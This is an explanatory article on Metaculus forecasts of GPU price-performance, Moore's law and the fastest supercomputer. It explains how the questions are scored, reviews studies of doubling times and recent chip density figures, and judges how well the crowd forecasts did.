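# Metaculus forecasts of GPU price-performance, Moore's law and the fastest supercomputer

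## How the questions are asked, measured and scored

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and receive a score once the outcome is clear. It originated with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Users state probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast, rather than buying and selling shares in an outcome as they would in a prediction market. Since 2017 its questions have included GPU price-performance, Moore's law and the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer.

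A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but AI developers now train most of their models on them. A GPU's price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys.

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, not its speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that this number had roughly doubled every year, counted on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Moore expected the pace to hold for at least ten more years. In 1975, by then at Intel, Moore revised the forecast to say that doubling would soon take about two years. Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies the count by 32, compared with 1,024 for yearly doubling. Many people now use "Moore's law" for any steady improvement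 in computing, and disputes over whether it has ended often arise because people mean different things by the term.

The fastest supercomputer is the machine ranked first on the TOP500, a list published every June and November since 1993. The ranking uses the Linpack test, which times how long a computer takes to solve a large, dense set of linear equations. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* notes that Linpack tests only one type of computation and that computers often perform differently on real applications.

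### Why one chip has several speeds

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Multiplying two numbers with fractional parts is one such operation. How many a chip can do per second depends on the number format, meaning how many bits each number takes. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a common 16-bit format carries about three. Most chips run much faster on shorter numbers, because these need smaller circuits and more of them fit through the same connection to memory each second. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models are mostly trained with 16 or fewer.

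A chip's theoretical peak speed is the number of operations it can do per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Its measured speed is lower because, in real work, the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data.

LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, shows how much the figures can vary. Its LX2 processor has 304 cores and a quoted 64-bit speed of 60.3 teraFLOP/s (60.3 trillion operations per second), according to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026). The machine has 13,789,440 cores, and therefore 45,360 processors. Dividing its scores by the number of processors gives four speeds for the same chip.

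| Measure | Whole machine (petaFLOP/s) | Per processor (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2,736 | 60.3 |
| Linpack, 64-bit | 2,198 | 48.5 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed formats | 7,920 | 175 |
| HPCG, 64-bit, heavy memory traffic | 22 | 0.49 |

The peak and Linpack figures come from the June list of TOP500 (2026). HPL-MxP is a variant of Linpack that lets the machine do most of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, and its score comes from Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. HPCG more closely resembles everyday scientific code, in which data movement is the bottleneck. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, at one hundredth of its Linpack speed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

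Which supercomputer is fastest depends on the measure. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, at 2,821 petaFLOP/s, but it achieves only 64% of that peak on Linpack, while LineShine achieves 80% of its own. On mixed formats, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s, more than twice LineShine's result. A question about "the fastest supercomputer" therefore has no answer without a specified test, and a question about GPUs has none without a specified number format. Some Metaculus questions avoid the need to choose a number format by using G3D Mark, a graphics benchmark score. It reflects how well a card draws three-dimensional scenes, which is not quite what an AI developer wants to know.

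### Prices and doubling times

Price can also be measured in more than one way. The launch price is what the manufacturer announces, and anyone can check it years later. The street price is what shops or resellers charge on a given day. If a card launches at \$700 and a shortage pushes its street price to \$1,400, its price-performance at the street price halves, although the chip is the same. Makers of data-centre chips often publish no price, so the rental price may be the only one available. Rent is charged per hour, so it gives operations per dollar instead of FLOP/s per dollar. It also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's margin.

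Forecasts and measurements of all these quantities become comparable as doubling times. If something grows by a factor *g* over *T* years at a constant rate, its doubling time *d* satisfies 2^(T/d) = g. Taking logarithms gives

$$d = T \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

If GPU price-performance rises tenfold in eight years, its doubling time is 8 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 2.4 years, which is growth of about 33% a year. If the final measurement used a street price at twice the launch price, the rise would be fivefold and the doubling time 3.4 years. Switching from one price to the other can therefore look like a change of trend, especially over short periods.

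### From question to answer

Suppose someone writes a question about the Linpack score, in exaFLOP/s, of the top machine on the November 2030 list. They first set a range, say 0 to 10, and make each end open or closed. Forecasters can put some probability beyond an end, and the answer can fall there, only if that end is open. Metaculus's older questions all had closed ends, which is awkward for hardware because a surprising result can easily fall outside the range.

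Each user then draws a probability curve over the range by moving sliders. The curve can combine up to five bell-shaped humps of different widths and weights, so a user can allow for both a delayed machine and a giant one. The probability that the answer lies between two values is the share of the area under the curve between them.

Metaculus combines these curves into the community prediction. It keeps only each user's latest forecast, gives more weight to recent ones and takes a median, so a few extreme forecasts have little effect. It leaves out bots by default. The result is also a curve, which readers usually see as three numbers: the median, with even odds on either side, and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The middle half of the forecast lies between those percentiles. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of all answers should fall in that range, with a quarter on each side.

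Nobody can change a forecast after the question's closing date. Metaculus now advises question writers to set that date just before the answer is known, but it used to advise setting it between half and two-thirds of the way from opening to resolution. Under the earlier guidance, a question that opened in 2018 about the year 2026 would have closed in 2022 or 2023, so its last community prediction should be judged as a forecast made years ahead.

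Administrators resolve the question using the source named in its text, here the TOP500 list. If the source disappears, they look for an equivalent, and if its method changes a lot, they try to find figures produced by the old method. If the facts remain unclear, the question resolves as "ambiguous" and nobody receives a score. A question on the price of ransomware kits resolved this way after Microsoft dropped the figure from its annual report. Since April 2023, Metaculus has used a separate verdict, "annulled", for questions where the facts are clear but the question was badly framed. Before then, "ambiguous" covered both cases.

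### The two scores

On a continuous range, any exact value has a probability of zero. Metaculus therefore scores the height of the curve at the true answer, with the range rescaled to a width of 1 so that a flat curve has a height of 1. The baseline score compares that height with a know-nothing forecast, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out:

$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln p(x) - \ln b}{2}$$

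Here *p(x)* is the height at the answer *x*. The constant *b* is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are, because the know-nothing forecast has a 5% probability beyond each open end. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 by trial, so that numerical and yes-or-no questions would have similar average scores.

The peer score replaces the know-nothing forecast with the *N* other forecasters:

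$$\text{peer score} = \frac{100}{2} \times \left( \ln p(x) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(x) \right)$$

Metaculus gives a general form of this formula that omits the 2, but its stated limits for numerical questions, +408 and −408, follow from the formula only if the 2 is included. The site keeps the height of every curve between 0.01 and about 35, and 100 × ln(35/0.01) is 816, which gives 408 when divided by 2.

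Suppose the earlier invented question, with both ends closed, resolves at 7.5 exaFLOP/s. Three forecasters had each spread some probability evenly between 7 and 8 exaFLOP/s. That interval is a tenth of the range, so a flat forecast would give it 10%.

| Forecaster | Probability on 7 to 8 | Height at the answer | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6% | 0.6 | −25.5 | +72.3 |
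| Ben | 2% | 0.2 | −80.5 | −10.1 |
| Cleo | 1% | 0.1 | −115.1 | −62.1 |

Ana does much better than the other forecasters but worse than someone who knew nothing. This happens when everybody extrapolates the same trend and the trend breaks. On an easy question, a forecaster can instead have a high baseline score and a negative peer score. At any moment, the forecasters' peer scores add up to zero, so they don't measure whether the crowd as a whole did well.

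The baseline score has its own weakness, since it depends on the range. If the author had offered a range of 0 to 20 exaFLOP/s, Ana's same 6% would have given a height of 1.2 and a baseline score of +9.1, but her peer score would not have changed. A good baseline score may partly reflect a wide range, so comparisons between questions need care.

Neither score gives credit for near misses. If the answer is 7.5, a forecast with a sharp peak at 7.3 gets no credit for being close if its curve is low at 7.5. Metaculus considered scoring rules that reward closeness, but its users were split in a survey and it kept the old rule, which it thought was simpler. An answer beyond an open end of the range has no curve height to score, so the site treats it like a yes-or-no question on whether the value would pass that end, according to the current version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

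A final score is an average over the whole time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, with zero for any period before the user's first forecast, so a user who joins late gets little credit even for an excellent forecast. Across all numerical questions resolved up to November 2023, the median baseline score was +14 and the median peer score was +3. The community prediction usually has a positive peer score because it is a median, which is less noisy than most of the individual forecasts it is taken from.

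### The record on AI questions

Two analyses from 2023 cover resolved AI questions in general, and they give rather different impressions. In one, Metaculus examined 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. It scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant 50% earns 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207. For numerical questions it used the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that rewards near misses. The community prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat forecast, and resampling the questions put the chance of that gap closing by luck below 0.1%. Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, but the margin on numerical questions is wide.

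The other analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), is less favorable. It covers a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, with prize money, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto computed the log score of the "Metaculus prediction" at each question's close, on a scale where zero matches a flat forecast and higher is better. This aggregate, since retired, gave more weight to users with good records. Its score averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Neither a longer wait between close and answer nor a larger crowd made a detectable difference to the score, but every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, so the test provides little evidence about very small crowds.

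The two analyses disagree partly because they measured accuracy differently. A log score penalizes confident wrong forecasts far more heavily than the measure Metaculus chose, and Metaculus staff noted that the community prediction had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. Neither analysis compared the forecasts with a simple trend line, which would be much harder to beat than a flat curve for hardware, where there are decades of data to extrapolate.

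Prieto also looked for bias by checking where the true value fell on each forecast curve. He found little or no bias across all 69 questions, but forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated both the number of research papers and the growth of computing power. Several of the computing questions were about the TOP500, which Prieto considers a poor proxy for AI progress because most of its machines run scientific simulations. Many questions also asked about the same series on different dates, so the 69 results are not independent. When forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many answers between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

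## Forecasts of GPU computing power per dollar

Metaculus users have forecast GPU price-performance as dollars per teraFLOP/s, graphics score per dollar, and the speed of a card at a fixed price. The graphics score questions are the clearest test so far, and their forecasts for June 2021 and January 2022 were far too high because GPU prices had risen sharply.

### The cost of a teraFLOP/s in 2018

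Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018) took forecasts from July 11, 2018 until the end of the year. The median across 47 forecasters was 26.5, with an interquartile range of 17.2 to 41.6. The unit is almost certainly US dollars, because the cheapest graphics cards of the time cost about that much per teraFLOP/s.

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, was tracking those cards. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) gives a record low launch price of \$0.03 per gigaFLOP/s, or \$30 per teraFLOP/s, in 32-bit arithmetic. A card set that record in 2017, and AI Impacts knew of nothing cheaper by early 2020, even after offering a \$20 bounty on Facebook. The crowd's forecast of \$26.5 differs from \$30 by less than the rounding in the AI Impacts figure, so it was probably a good forecast.

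Metaculus nevertheless resolved the question as ambiguous. This is only a guess, but the reason may be the word "tabulated", which makes the answer depend on someone else's table. Wikipedia kept a list of the lowest prices per gigaFLOP/s from 1961 onward, and the last entry in the copy that AI Impacts reproduced dates from October 2017. If Metaculus meant this list and nobody had added a card for 2018, the administrators had no number to use.

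### Graphics performance per dollar in the GPU shortage

The tournament that Prieto analyzed included questions on G3D Mark per dollar. G3D Mark is a score from the benchmarking company PassMark, which also lists current shop prices. The Metaculus question *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /\$)* was about the best available GPU on each of several dates.

| | June 14, 2021 | January 14, 2022 |
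|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 74 | 45 |
| Median | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| Middle half | 60.8 to 67.6 | 61.2 to 75.3 |
| Range offered | 35 to 95 | 40 to 120 |
| Result | 40.8 | below 40 (about 23.2) |
| Baseline score | −158.9 | −63.7 |
| Peer score | +10.4 | +35.6 |

Based on the baseline score for June 2021, the crowd's probability density at 40.8, averaged over the life of the question, was about one twenty-fourth that of a know-nothing forecast. The crowd's median for January 2022 was further off, at almost three times the true value, but the crowd lost fewer points because all values below the floor of 40 counted the same and its forecast was wider. Even so, the crowd gave values below 40 only a 2% probability, compared with 5% in a know-nothing forecast. Individual forecasters did even worse on average, as the peer scores show.

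These two questions had the lowest log scores of the 69 resolved in the tournament. A Metaculus employee commented that Prieto's analysis seemed unfair because it scored forecasts as they stood when questions closed, and many closed more than a year before the answer was known. The employee preferred scores averaged over time. The baseline scores in the table are averaged this way and are still very poor.

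Rising prices explain the misses better than changes in hardware do. A card's G3D Mark hardly changes once it is on sale, so slower chips cannot explain why G3D Mark per dollar fell from 40.8 to about 23.2 in seven months. If the best-value cards stayed the same, their prices rose by about 76% in that time. Disrupted supply chains and demand from cryptocurrency miners were raising prices. Forecasters could not react to most of the rise because forecasting had closed in February 2021 for the June date and in March 2021 for the following January.

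The Metaculus forecasts implied modest growth, with medians for June 2021 and January 2022 only 7% apart. *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, a 2017 study by AI Impacts, found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, which would mean 12% growth in seven months. The study used archived copies of PassMark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile of each list to avoid unusual prices at the very top.

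Forecasters did much better at predicting speed alone. Barnett (2020) asked in *What will the top GPU score be on Passmark* for the highest score on January 1, 2021. The 51 forecasters predicted 25,400, and the actual score was 25,382. This is weak evidence, though, because forecasting stayed open until two days before that date, when anyone could look up the leading card.

Later events also fit a temporary price shock. The result for a later date in the same group was 80.1, more than three times the January 2022 value and a larger gain than any new generation of chips brings. By 2023 Nvidia and AMD, the two main makers of graphics cards, had too much stock because they had overbought late in the shortage, according to the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus (2023). A smaller episode occurred in 2017, when AI Impacts saw the price of a FLOP/s rise and attributed the increase to cryptocurrency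 miners. A forecaster who knew of that episode had reason to give a wider distribution, with more probability on years of poor price-performance.

After the 80.1 result, Metaculus still had questions open for two later dates, with median forecasts of 213 (interquartile range 134 to 286) and 236 (156 to 352). Going from 80.1 to 213 would take 1.4 doublings, or a little over five years at the earlier PassMark growth rate.

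### How fast price-performance has grown

Published estimates of the doubling time range from 1.5 to more than 5 years, so forecasters had to choose which trend to extrapolate. The 2017 study by AI Impacts found relatively slow growth. Besides the PassMark result, it found that theoretical 32-bit speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, whereas the figure for computing in general had grown tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years.

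For its 2020 study, AI Impacts collected 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs and tracked the lowest price per FLOP/s, again excluding the most extreme bargains. That price fell tenfold in about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit multiply-and-add operations, which Nvidia's newer chips perform in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. At these rates, computing power per dollar doubles every 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, respectively. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly catching up because designers were giving it more of the chip, which cannot continue indefinitely.

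In 2022, Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, found a faster trend in 32-bit computing power per dollar. Its *Trends in GPU price performance* fitted a line through 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI thought part of that difference came from laboratories choosing better cards over time, and recommended about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time.

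AI Impacts estimated that 32-bit speed per dollar doubles every 5.1 years, while Epoch AI estimated 2.46 years. The estimates differ partly because AI Impacts followed the cheapest hardware and Epoch AI averaged over everything released. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value card of each month, its doubling time rose to 2.95 years. The AI Impacts figure drops to about 3.8 years with launch prices instead of street prices and a series starting in 2007 instead of 2011. Together, these adjustments narrow the gap to under a year.

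Two studies from 2026 focus on the chips that AI companies buy. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 models from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed rose by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%. Speed per dollar rose by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. They left about a third of the models out of the price analysis because Nvidia seldom announces an official price for its top chips and large buyers negotiate their own.

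Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* instead measures how much performance the average dollar bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold, across 24 chip types, by the money spent on them. The result grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

| Study | What it tracks | Years | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
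| AI Impacts, 2017 | PassMark score, near-cheapest GPUs, street prices | to 2017 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 32-bit, near-cheapest GPUs, street prices | 2011–2020 | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit multiply-and-add, near-cheapest GPUs, street prices | 2015–2020 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit, best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 |
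| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 32-bit, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, launch prices | 2007–2025 | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 16-bit, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, launch prices | 2007–2025 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Bit-operations, AI chips by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

Number format accounts for much of the spread. At 32 bits, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved at almost exactly the rate that Epoch AI found in 2022 for all GPUs. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speed in the 16-bit series. The 16-bit trend is faster partly because later chips added 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores. On models with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit speed per dollar took 14 years to double. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) charts 32-bit speed, so it leaves out the gains from shorter formats.

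The newer Epoch AI series counts bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. This is meant to avoid the choice of format, since a chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same count in both. It works less well for the newest hardware. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, so its count depends on the format used.

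Weighting by spending can raise the average even when no chip has become cheaper. On Epoch AI's scale, an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, has a value of 1.00 at its 2025 price, and the newer GB300 has 2.33. If buyers split their money equally between the two, the average is 1.67. If they then move entirely to the GB300, it rises by 40%. Something like this happened in 2025, when most of the spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The average had grown only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then it roughly doubled in a year. Three years of data with one big change of generation are weak evidence for a long forecast.

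The series also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Inflation matters less, since Epoch AI's growth rate is 49% in the constant 2025 dollars it uses and 45% in ordinary dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues use ordinary dollars throughout, so the 45% is the fairer comparison for their 41% for 16-bit arithmetic.

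### When a teraFLOP/s will cost less than a dollar

Metaculus also asks when one teraFLOP/s will cost under \$1. In 2025, the median forecast from 79 forecasters was April 30, 2030, with an interquartile range of March 2027 to June 2034, as listed beside Metaculus' *When will the first zetta-FLOPS performer appear?* (2021). In another reading from 2025, the median was six weeks later.

Together with the 2018 forecast, this gives an implied rate of progress. From July 2018 to April 2030 is 11.8 years, and the price falls by a factor of 26.5:

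$$d = 11.8 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 26.5} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}$$

The ends of the interquartile range give doubling times of 1.8 and 3.4 years. The central figure almost exactly matches Epoch AI's 2022 trend, but this may be luck, because the starting price is itself a forecast from a question that never got an answer. The two questions may also measure cost differently, since one concerns the lowest price in a table and the other the cost of a teraFLOP/s.

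The 2030 forecast for 32-bit arithmetic looks early when measured against a real card. AMD's RX 7600 came out in 2023 at \$269.99 with a 32-bit speed of 21.4 teraFLOP/s, or \$12.6 per teraFLOP/s. That price would have to halve every 1.9 years to reach \$1 by April 2030. It would reach \$1 in mid-2032 at Epoch AI's halving time of 2.46 years, and in about 2042 at AI Impacts' halving time of 5.1 years.

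The RX 7600 figures come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay that takes a much bolder view. In its fitted curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached about 0.93 years by 2023. Even if the doubling time had stayed there, the price per teraFLOP/s would have fallen below \$1 by late 2026. AI chips were still far above that price at the end of 2025, when the Epoch AI average was 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. That is about \$11 per 16-bit teraFLOP/s, or somewhat more if the count for the newest chips reflects their 4-bit speed.

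The date when the average price of a teraFLOP/s on AI chips falls below \$1 depends heavily on the number format. If Epoch AI's 49% growth continues, it will be around the start of 2032 at 16 bits, spring 2030 at 8 bits and mid-2028 at 4 bits. The crowd's median is close to the 8-bit date, and the middle half of its forecast covers all three dates. Because the formats give such different dates, a wide forecast is reasonable even for someone who is confident about the growth rate.

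Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, expected slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they estimated the lowest price of a gigaFLOP/s on a widely used processor, in 2021 dollars, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, on when the computing power for transformative AI might become affordable. The superforecasters' median prices implied a halving time of 4.1 years, against Cotra's 2.5. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The tournament question was about the cheapest common processor, similar to the AI Impacts series, where 4.1 years is an ordinary result. Cotra estimated the price of computing power useful for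 training AI, which has fallen faster. Cotra also put the halving time from 2008 to 2018 at three to four years, so the 2.5-year estimate already assumed some acceleration.

### A \$400 graphics card in 2030

Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a \$400 GPU* (2024) is about how an ordinary Nvidia graphics card costing \$400 in December 2030 will perform, with the RTX 4060 set to 100. The median forecast is 241, with an interquartile range of 183 to 329. Only six people have made a forecast, so one more could change these numbers considerably.

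The RTX 4060 cost \$299 when it came out in 2023, according to Technical City's *GPU price to performance ranking*. At the same performance per dollar, a \$400 card would already score 134. The median forecast of 241 is 1.8 times that, over seven and a half years, which implies that performance per dollar doubles every 8.8 years. The middle half of the forecast implies doubling times from 5.8 to almost 17 years.

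Part of this slowness comes from inflation, because the question uses 2030 dollars. If inflation is 3% a year, \$400 in 2030 will be worth about \$320 in 2023 dollars, and the doubling time shortens to 6.4 years. That is still far longer than the doubling time in any trend for AI chips. Tensor Cores and shorter number formats produced much of the progress in data centres, but they add little to performance on a conventional graphics benchmark.

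Judging by recent cards, the six forecasters may even be too optimistic. Nvidia released the RTX 5060 in 2025 at \$299, the same price as the RTX 4060, and Technical City rates it only 7% faster. That is an improvement of a little over 3% a year, while reaching the median forecast would take about 8% a year.

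## Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

Metaculus appears to have no question on when Moore's law will end. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* covers a 2022 tournament on 30 long-run trends, including the speed of the fastest supercomputer but not the number of transistors on a chip.

The nearest general question is Metaculus' *Will cost-adjusted IT technology be worse than it was 8 years* (2018), which resolves yes if this happens in any quarter before 2030. When it closed in January 2023, the median forecast among 75 forecasters was 22%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 33%. The end of Moore's law alone would not be enough for a yes, because performance per dollar would still rise by 74% in eight years even if it took ten years to double. A yes would require soaring prices or a collapse in production, so 22% seems high, unless many forecasters had in mind a war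 over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Another Metaculus question, on transistor density in China, is more closely related to Moore's law. Both its answer and whether the law has ended depend on how one counts transistors.

### Transistors per chip, per square millimetre and per dollar

Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) charts the highest transistor count of any microprocessor in each year from 1971 to 2021. The count doubled about every two years. Comparing Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, with two recent Nvidia AI chips gives a rough update. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres of silicon, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in his early 2017 essay *The End of Moore’s Law*. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion, according to *The Law That Ate The World* (2026). The other figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and reported die sizes.

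| | Intel 4004 (1971) | Nvidia A100 (2020) | Nvidia B200 (2024) | Doubling time since 1971 | Doubling time since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 2,300 | 54 billion | 208 billion | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per die | 2,300 | 54 billion | 104 billion | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Transistors per mm² | 190 | 66 million | about 130 million | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |

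A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished part a customer buys. The transistor count per package has doubled about 26 times since 1971. About 19 of those doublings came from higher density and seven from using more silicon.

A single die can hardly get any larger, because a lithography machine prints each layer in one exposure of at most 858 square millimetres, and the A100 already covered 826. Nvidia got around the limit by joining two nearly full-size dies with a link so fast that software treats them as one GPU, so the number of transistors per package kept doubling every two years while density grew more slowly. Rubin, the generation after the B200's, uses a process with roughly 180 million transistors per square millimetre, which continues density's pace of doubling every four years.

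Splitting a chip into smaller dies can also save money. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* without a defect is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8 cm² dies work, compared with 67% of 4 cm² dies. Using the smaller dies therefore yields about 1.5 times as much usable silicon per wafer, though joining them adds some cost.

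Cost per transistor is the hardest of the three to measure, because chipmakers keep their wafer prices secret. Milind Shah of Google argued at a chip conference in 2023 that it stopped falling around 2012, with the 28-nanometre generation. The newest processes seem to have made little difference. TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, promises at least 15% more density from its 2-nanometre process than from its 3-nanometre one, and press estimates of the extra price per wafer range from about 10% to 50%. With a 15% density gain, the cost per transistor would fall by 4% at the low estimate and rise by 30% at the high one. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the cheapest components, so the law in its original sense arguably ended more than a decade ago.

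### Brooks against Intel

Brooks declared Moore's law over in 2017, using a definition based on component size. Doubling the number of components in a given area requires shrinking each one to 71% of its former width and length. At 5 nanometres, a feature is only about 20 silicon atoms wide, and much below that, quantum effects dominate. Brooks knew that computing per dollar was still growing thanks to GPUs and multicore chips, but thought counting this as Moore's law changed the definition too much.

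One weakness of the physical argument is that "5 nanometres" is the name of a manufacturing process, not the distance between its transistors. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured a chip from TSMC's N6, a process of the 7-nanometre class. Their figures imply that the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, are about 6 nanometres wide. But neighbouring gates are 57 nanometres apart, and transistor density depends on the spacing. Brooks was right that some parts were nearly as thin as they could be, but manufacturers still had room to pack them closer. Transistor density on Nvidia's top AI chips rose about fivefold between 2017 and 2024.

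An industry roadmap also wrongly suggested that shrinking transistors further would stop making economic sense by 2021, as Physics Today reported in *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). It predicted that manufacturers would stack transistors in layers instead, and some have since begun to stack whole dies.

Intel defines Moore's law by the number of transistors per device, and its *Moore's Law* counts new packaging among the advances that will carry the law beyond 2025. On this definition, the law can continue for as long as packages grow. Intel's target of a trillion transistors by 2030 is still below the old pace, since it implies a doubling time of 2.6 years from the B200's 208 billion in 2024. Intel sells both chips and packaging, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a definition that includes both.

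In the OECD essay *The end of Moore's law?*, Kressel accepts that transistors are close to the physical limits of shrinking but considers fears of stagnation in computing power premature. That position seems the most defensible. Brooks's definition is more useful for forecasting what transistors will cost, since a package with twice the silicon costs more to make, and Intel's for forecasting how powerful a single part can become.

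### A Chinese process above 150 million transistors per square millimetre

Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, the most advanced of them, uses older machines and exposes some layers several times. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater* (2023) is about whether a Chinese factory will pass 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. In late 2024, the median forecast from 24 forecasters was 72%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 50% to 85%. By June 2026, the median was 76%. The question closes on January 1, 2027.

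By the industry's usual measure, SMIC is well short. Ahmad and Wagner, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC makes with its newest process, N+3. They used the Bohr metric, which combines the densities of two standard circuits:

$$\text{density} = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{transistors in a NAND gate}}{\text{area of the gate}} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{transistors in a flip-flop}}{\text{area of the flip-flop}}$$

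SMIC's N+3 process has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, according to a summary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that N+3 is 38% behind Intel's 18A process.

SMIC would probably need two more generations to reach the threshold. The summary gives 137.8 million for SMIC's theoretical next process, about the same as TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and 163.6 million for the SMIC process after that.

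Huawei calculates density differently. A paper by He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, gives an "equivalent" density of about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for its 2026 successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to the news site 凤凰网 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Both figures are above 150 million.

The increase comes from stacking two dies of equal size. If Huawei's density figure divides the transistors on both dies by the area of one, the new chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than the old one. An analyst quoted by 凤凰网 thinks SMIC made the second die with an older process, which would explain the drop, but Huawei says it used the same process for both generations. The lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture,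 report says* (Downing, 2026), so it is unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked.

Huawei also says the 55% gain would have taken three years of ordinary shrinking (Deng, 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). That rate implies a doubling time of 4.7 years, a little longer than for Nvidia's chips. Stacking may not produce such a jump again soon, because Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million, only 24% above the 2026 figure.

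The Metaculus question is about the density of a process, but stacking finished dies is packaging. With less than a month left, the question will most likely resolve no, and the 76% forecast looks much too high unless the administrators accept Huawei's own count.

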